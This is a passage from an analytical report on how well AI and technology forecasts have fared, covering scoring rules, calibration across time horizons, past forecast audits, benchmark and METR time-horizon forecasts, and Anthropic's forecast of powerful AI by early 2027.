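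Related questions that resolve together can also reward overconfidence in a contest for first place. Suppose ten milestones will all arrive by 2030 if investment in AI continues, and none will if it slumps, and the two outcomes are equally likely. An honest forecaster gives each milestone a 50% chance and gets an average Brier score of 0.25 either way. A forecaster who gives each one 100% gets either 0, a perfect score, or 1, the worst possible. Lower scores are better, and this forecaster's expected score is 0.5, but he has a 50% chance of finishing first however many honest forecasters enter. Paleka and colleagues describe the same strategy for questions that hinge on a presidential election. A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasters the best expected score, but that doesn't guarantee them the best chance of winning a prize for first place. Organisers can treat the ten milestones as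 one question, or pay by score instead of rank.

Forecasts that depend on a condition may never get a score. The forecaster in the report's first example gave the bookkeeping milestone a 70% chance by 2030 if investment continued and 20% if it slumped. If investment continues, nobody can check the 20%, so the difference between the two numbers, which is the most useful part of the forecast, goes untested. Organisers can score the forecaster's probability for the condition, and they can look at many similar pairs of forecasts, where some of the conditions will come true. Neither check helps much with a unique event such as an international pause in AI development.

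A forecast can also change what happens, as Moore's law did. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent and may alert regulators, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment. If A's forecast alarms a government into delaying the milestone until after 2030, A's score goes from 0.48 to 1.48. Stating the assumed policy helps, because the organiser can then set the forecast aside if the policy changes, but it also makes the forecast conditional, so it may never be scored.

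### From one year to twenty

Most scorable results come from questions about the next year or two, but many of the forecasts that matter look ten or twenty years ahead. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. There is no evidence on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI.

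Short-range and long-range forecasts draw on different knowledge. To forecast a test score a year ahead, it helps to know which models companies are about to release and how fast scores have been rising. A twenty-year forecast depends more on whether that trend lasts, and a forecaster's good one-year record may come entirely from a period when it did. Forecasters also get less practice at long range, since a career may give them forty one-year results to learn from but only two twenty-year results that don't overlap. Rewards for accuracy also motivate forecasters less when they are further away, and Hoga and Lehmann expect impatience to distort long-range forecasts more than the short-range ones they studied.

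Organisers can partly test whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts by scoring the same people at one, two and five years and measuring how quickly their lead over a simple baseline shrinks. If the lead is gone by year five, there is little reason to trust the dates they give for events twenty years away. If some of it remains, projecting it to twenty years still means extrapolating a trend from three points. Short-range scores are more useful for ruling people out, since someone who is badly overconfident about next year is unlikely to be well calibrated about 2046.

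## How accurate past forecasts have been

Few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can measure calibration. But researchers have checked well over a thousand older forecasts of technology in general, some reaching decades ahead. The AI record is shorter and consists mostly of test-score predictions made a few years in advance.

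### Forecasts of technology in general

The US Department of Defense paid for the largest of these checks to get a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the study, which Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an analytics firm, finished in 2012. Her team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents by academics, companies and governments. It judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess and found evidence to check 1,055. For those, the team checked whether the predicted event had happened and whether it came near the predicted date.

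Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing by a statistically significant margin. Forecasts based on numerical trends beat those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts beat longer ones. Forecasts about computers, robots and autonomous systems were more accurate than those about other technologies. The team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so much of the variation came from chance or from factors it had not recorded.

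*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts forecast the highest number of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen. Forecasts from government documents took more interpretation to check but succeeded about as often as the rest. Mullins was one of the paper's four authors, so it does not independently confirm the Tauri Group's results.

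The advantage in timing matters most to anyone forecasting a milestone's date, but two things may exaggerate it. People can fit a trend only where someone has kept measurements, and there are plenty in computing, which had one of the best forecasting records. Numerical trends may therefore have done well partly because people used them on easier subjects. The team also could check only about half of the forecasts that were specific enough. If events that happen leave more documents than events that don't, the half it checked will look more accurate than the whole.

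Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, reached a more favorable conclusion about long-range forecasts. They graded predictions from the 1990s about the drones, guns, missiles and electronic warfare technology that would appear by 2020, and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put that accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

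This can be reconciled with the finding that accuracy fades with distance. A 1995 forecast that a technology will appear by 2020 is right whether it appears in 1999 or 2019, so it tests whether the technology will appear but barely tests the timing. Military technology also develops slowly. Kott explains in War on the Rocks that a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades to go from a concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. Many of the systems of 2020 were therefore probably visible in laboratories and budgets in the 1990s. AI forecasters get much less warning of this kind.

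In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of reviewers judged fewer than half of them good and timely. If Kahn and Wiener meant a 90% chance by "very likely", about 90 of the forecasts should have been correct. Their forecasts about computers and communication did better, with about 80% correct.

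The most recent of these checks covers a journal instead of a method. In *Hindsight to foresight*, Barbosa, Lyra and colleagues (2024) used software to search 203 articles in the *European Journal of Futures Research* for dated predictions, then cleaned up the results by hand. They found 214 predicted events, 52 of them due by the end of 2023. They compared those 52 with official statistics, academic papers and news reports, but deliberately did not mark them right or wrong, so the study gives no success rate. They say that only a few happened exactly as expected, many came partly true, many others did not happen, and a few went the opposite way.

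Several forecasts overestimated how fast people would adopt digital technology. One article predicted that 50.1 billion objects would be connected to the internet by 2020, but the actual number was about 12 billion. Others predicted fully autonomous cars on the roads in 2019 and mass production of Google's self-driving car in 2020. Forecasters also misjudged physical resources. One article said oil extraction would peak in 2015, but production kept rising until 2019.

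The sample of journal articles tends to understate how accurate forecasts are. Some articles described several contradictory scenarios, and Barbosa and colleagues counted events from all of them, even though the scenarios could not all come true. The pandemic also disrupted events forecast for 2020 to 2022. Forecasters placed 76% of the 214 events in round years such as 2030 and 2050, which suggests many of the dates were only meant as rough guides.

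Checks of past forecasts can also contain errors. Four of the 52 events were legal targets for the share of biofuel in fuel sold at petrol stations, rising from 8% in 2015 to 15% in 2018. They appear to come from a 2015 article on Finnish road transport, but Barbosa and colleagues compared them with figures from the US government's *Annual Energy Outlook*.

| Study | Forecasts checked | Test | Result |
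|---|---|---|---|
| Tauri Group, described by New Space Economy | 1,055 from many fields | Did the event happen, and near the forecast date? | Six of eight methods beat random guessing; numerical trends beat opinion |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | Did it appear by 2020? | 76% or better |
| Albright | 100 innovations, up to 33 years ahead | Did it happen by 2000? | Under 50%; about 80% for computers and communication |
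| Barbosa and colleagues | 52 events due by 2023 | Comparison with the outcome, without a verdict | Only a few happened exactly as expected |

The success rates can't be ranked because the tests differ. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 predicts that ten technologies will arrive by 2020, and eight do, spread evenly between 1996 and 2020. The forecaster scores 80% if a technology only has to arrive by the predicted date, but about 20% if the prediction must also be within five years of the true date, because only about two of the technologies arrived in 2015 or later.

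### Early predictions of human-level AI

Most early forecasts of human-level AI whose dates have passed were wrong. The experts Gordon and Helmer questioned in 1964 expected a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test by 1990, and Hans Moravec expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 AI timeline predictions in 2012. They reported that experts' dates looked no different from other people's, and many writers have since cited this as evidence that AI expertise is useless for forecasting. But in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which runs large surveys of AI researchers, traced the result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The comparison therefore gives no reason to ignore experts. Even if the two groups had given similar dates, that wouldn't have shown that expertise is useless, because both groups could have been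 relying on the same good information.

The failures also don't show that people who predict human-level AI are always too optimistic, because until it arrives, a forecast can only be proved wrong by being too early. Suppose ten people in 1970 had each predicted a different year: 1980, 1990, and so on up to 2070. By 2026, five of them would have been proved wrong, all by being too early. If human-level AI then arrived in 2035, a sixth would have been too early and the other four too late.

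### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts with nearer deadlines can overestimate or underestimate progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI tests. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was about 50%, so AI had made almost four years of expected progress in one year. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, also rose faster than predicted. But progress was slower than predicted on a test of whether image-recognition systems could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

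A larger group made the same kind of mistake the following year, when 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Four of these questions gave the following results on AI.

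| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended largely on the same advance in language models. If they count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to 1.

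Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Even the combined forecasts did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, both of which suit simple rules. The result is therefore not evidence that extending the trend would have predicted the olympiad medal, but it is consistent with the Tauri Group's finding that numerical trends are hard to beat with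 human judgement.

The same participants were far too optimistic about climate technology, so their underestimates of AI progress did not simply reflect pessimism about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

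The tournament's longer-range AI forecasts are still unresolved. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and domain experts gave 9%. Only five domain experts answered this question, according to Hadshar, who analysed these answers with the institute. Both groups also forecast when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests of skill. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

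The experts' better record on near-term AI questions doesn't establish that their date is more likely to be right. The institute looked for a similar link in its own data, between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters don't agree on the distant future any more than the others do, so selecting them doesn't resolve the disagreement. Short-range skill may still help with long-range questions, but nobody can check this yet because the answers aren't known.

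### Trends, panels and a scenario since 2025

Forecasters who extended METR's trend in time horizons have also underestimated recent progress. A small backtest in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026) fitted a trend to the leading models released in 2023 and 2024 and compared it with the eight leading models that came later. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the predicted one.

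A factor of 3.6 is 1.8 doublings, so if horizons doubled every six months on the earlier trend, the later models were about eleven months ahead of it. Most forecasters who looked only at how well the line fitted would have allowed for a smaller error.

The forecast missed for all eight models, but these are not eight independent tests. If growth sped up in 2024, every later model would be above the old line, so the eight misses may reflect a single change. The chance of a fair coin landing the same way eight times in a row, 1 in 128, therefore overstates the strength of the evidence. Malo and colleagues warn that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may also have affected the result. Nobody could have made this forecast at the end of 2024 with the same data, because METR hadn't yet published its measure.

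A forecast recorded at the time is better evidence. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from late 2025, extended METR's time-horizon trend to the end of 2026 and got about 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% success. AI reached that level more than seven months early. In May 2026, METR published time horizons of 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable, but the 80% figure is well below that limit.

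The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by December. This was nearly the same as the forecast from extrapolating the trend, but the panel made it half a year later and with more information. Growth from 1.5 hours in the spring to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of almost seven months. If the experts had applied METR's doubling time of 131 days to the longest time horizon then available, they would have forecast between five and six hours.

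The experts' forecast is for the end of the year, so any judgment of its accuracy is still provisional. Press reports put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a work week. If they are right, its 80% horizon would be about eight hours, assuming the usual five-to-one ratio between the two. That is more than twice the experts' median forecast. However, the ratio varies between models, and METR's newest measurements use a different set of tasks.

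Using models released up to April 2026, Malo and colleagues projected that AI would reach a work-week horizon around December 2026 if the trend since 2023 continued, and in November 2027 if the slower trend since 2019 did. OpenAI released Astra in September. If the second-hand reports of its horizon are right, the projection from the recent trend was about three months too late, and the one from the longer trend was more than a year too late. The three-month error is well within the noise in METR's measurements.

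AI forecasts can also be too fast, as *AI 2027* was for 2025. When its authors later graded the scenario's predictions for that year, they put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the measures they could quantify. At that rate, developments that the scenario places two years after its publication would take just over three years. The authors graded themselves and chose which measures to count, but they had no obvious reason to make their own forecast look too fast.

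*AI 2027* drew partly on an accelerating curve and predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. Redwood's post extended a straight line and predicted slower progress than occurred in 2026. These errors fit a trend that sped up once, around 2024, and has since grown at a steadier rate, but they also fit a curve that accelerates more gently than the one behind *AI 2027*. The two forecasts cover different periods and measures, so they can't show which explanation is right.

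### Where forecasts were too slow and where they were too fast

Since 2021, AI has mostly reached given scores on written and coding tests sooner than forecasters expected, but they have predicted too early a date for events that need factories, roads, permits or changes in how people work. Much older forecasts show the same pattern. The 1964 panel, for example, predicted office automation too early.

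Malo and colleagues found a similar gap between capability and use in current software. By their figures, AI's time horizons have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023. Yet in-house software fell from 14.0% of American software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while the share for packaged software rose. These national accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would not show it if a team built more with the same staff. Buying habits may be starting to change, though much more slowly than test scores. In a McKinsey survey cited in the paper, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with AI.

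Human-level AI does not fit neatly into this division. It is mostly a software milestone, yet some forecasters from the 1960s to the 1990s expected it too soon. One explanation is that they had no measure to extrapolate. Another is that their idea of the milestone included everything people can do, including tasks whose difficulty nobody had noticed. Both problems still affect forecasts of human-level AI, but not forecasts of next year's score on the MATH benchmark. The recent run of underestimates is therefore a weak reason to forecast an earlier date for human-level AI.

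Selective reporting probably accounts for some of the pattern, since a milestone that AI reached three years early is more newsworthy than one it reached on time. Researchers also build tests around skills that AI seems close to learning, and forecasters then write questions about those tests. The questions would therefore tend to cover skills that were improving faster than expected, even if just as many were improving more slowly.

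The order in which questions resolve can exaggerate the pattern further. Forecasters in the tournament predicted the year in which AI would win an olympiad gold medal. That question could appear among the 2025 results only because AI had already won one. If it hadn't, the question would have stayed open and nobody would have counted it as a case of slow progress. The questions about scores on fixed dates don't have this bias.

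Selective reporting is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, however. Steinhardt and the tournament's organisers both chose their questions before anyone knew the answers, and the organisers published participants' poor forecasts about climate technology as well as those about AI. Progress was faster than forecast on all three of the tournament's benchmark questions. But it was slower than expected on one of Steinhardt's tests, and the 2016 survey of AI researchers had as many milestones forecast too early as too late. The evidence suggests that forecasters did underestimate language models between 2021 and 2026, but that the published examples make the error look more general than it was.

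Forecasters can also learn from such errors. If they have added a year's worth of progress to their estimates because their last few forecasts underestimated it, they may overestimate it next. Anyone who wants to correct a current forecast for past bias needs to know whether the forecaster has already done so.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

The most prominent AI forecast that can soon be checked is Anthropic's. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It described them as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Redwood's post reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

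The forecast names a period and a capability but has no resolution criterion. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest description of the capability. The powerful AI it describes can prove unsolved theorems, write excellent novels and, without supervision, carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The developer can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

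Redwood Research turned this forecast into a test. In its reading, powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work at any given company in most fields, and automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood will count the forecast as wrong if AI obviously can't do any of these three things by the start of July 2027. This rule is generous, because meeting just one condition would leave the forecast's accuracy undecided. Anthropic has not agreed to Redwood's reading.

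A judge who kept closer to Anthropic's words could reach a different verdict on the same system. Suppose that in March 2027 an AI produces mathematics that would win a leading prize but still needs a scientist to choose its biology experiments. Someone who reads "intellectual capabilities" as the ability to solve hard problems might say the forecast had come true in several disciplines and argue about whether those were most disciplines. Under Redwood's test, the forecast would have failed unless the system could also run AI research or do most office work. "Emerge" is also ambiguous, because Anthropic could have such a system for months before outsiders saw it.

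The probability Anthropic meant is just as unclear. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but Redwood's post notes that Amodei and the company have also used phrases such as "could" and "pretty well on track", which might mean only 25%. The post's own forecast was 6%. The next table shows how strongly each outcome would favour one forecast over the other, under three readings of Anthropic's forecast.

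| Probability Anthropic meant | If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 to 1 for Redwood | 4 to 1 for Anthropic |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 for Redwood | 8 to 1 for Anthropic |
| 80% | 4.7 to 1 for Redwood | 13 to 1 for Anthropic |

Each figure is the probability one forecaster gave the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. At 50%, a miss would count only mildly against Anthropic, while a success would count heavily against Redwood. Anthropic could have made a miss more informative by stating its probability and what it expected along the way.

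In one forecast of an intermediate step toward powerful AI, Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood's post concludes that the 90% forecast did not come true on time, but calls the situation complicated. By late 2025, AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to the company's products, and a larger share of their throwaway scripts. Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on whose code is counted and which kinds. Anthropic staff also reported that AI was speeding them up by only 20% to 40%, so even a clearly correct forecast would have been weak evidence of how close powerful AI was.

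Redwood's post filled in the other steps by working backward from powerful AI in March 2027. On that path, by June 2026 AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take people two weeks. By September 2026 it would usually succeed at tasks that take many months, and by December it would take over virtually all research engineering. The post suggests halving METR's horizons for comparison, because work inside a company is harder than the test tasks. That would reduce Astra's reported horizon of one work week to about 20 hours, far short of many months. For Anthropic's forecast to come true, horizons would now have to increase enormously within a few months. Clark later estimated a 60% chance of an AI that can build its own successor by the end of 2028, which is hard to reconcile with a confident forecast of powerful AI by early 2027.

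Redwood's post forecast the nearer steps too late, though. It predicted that by early 2027 AI would succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a company's engineers a full working day. By the same conversion, Claude Mythos reached that level in spring 2026, around nine months sooner. The post also predicted that AI would speed up research engineering about twofold by early 2027, but Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the speed-up was already twofold in August 2026.

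Scoring Anthropic's forecast as right or wrong in July 2027 will not measure how close it came. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, Anthropic will have missed its window by less than a year, while the median date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers will have been about twenty years too late. The ranked probability score would give credit for being closer, but it requires a probability for each date, which Anthropic did not publish.
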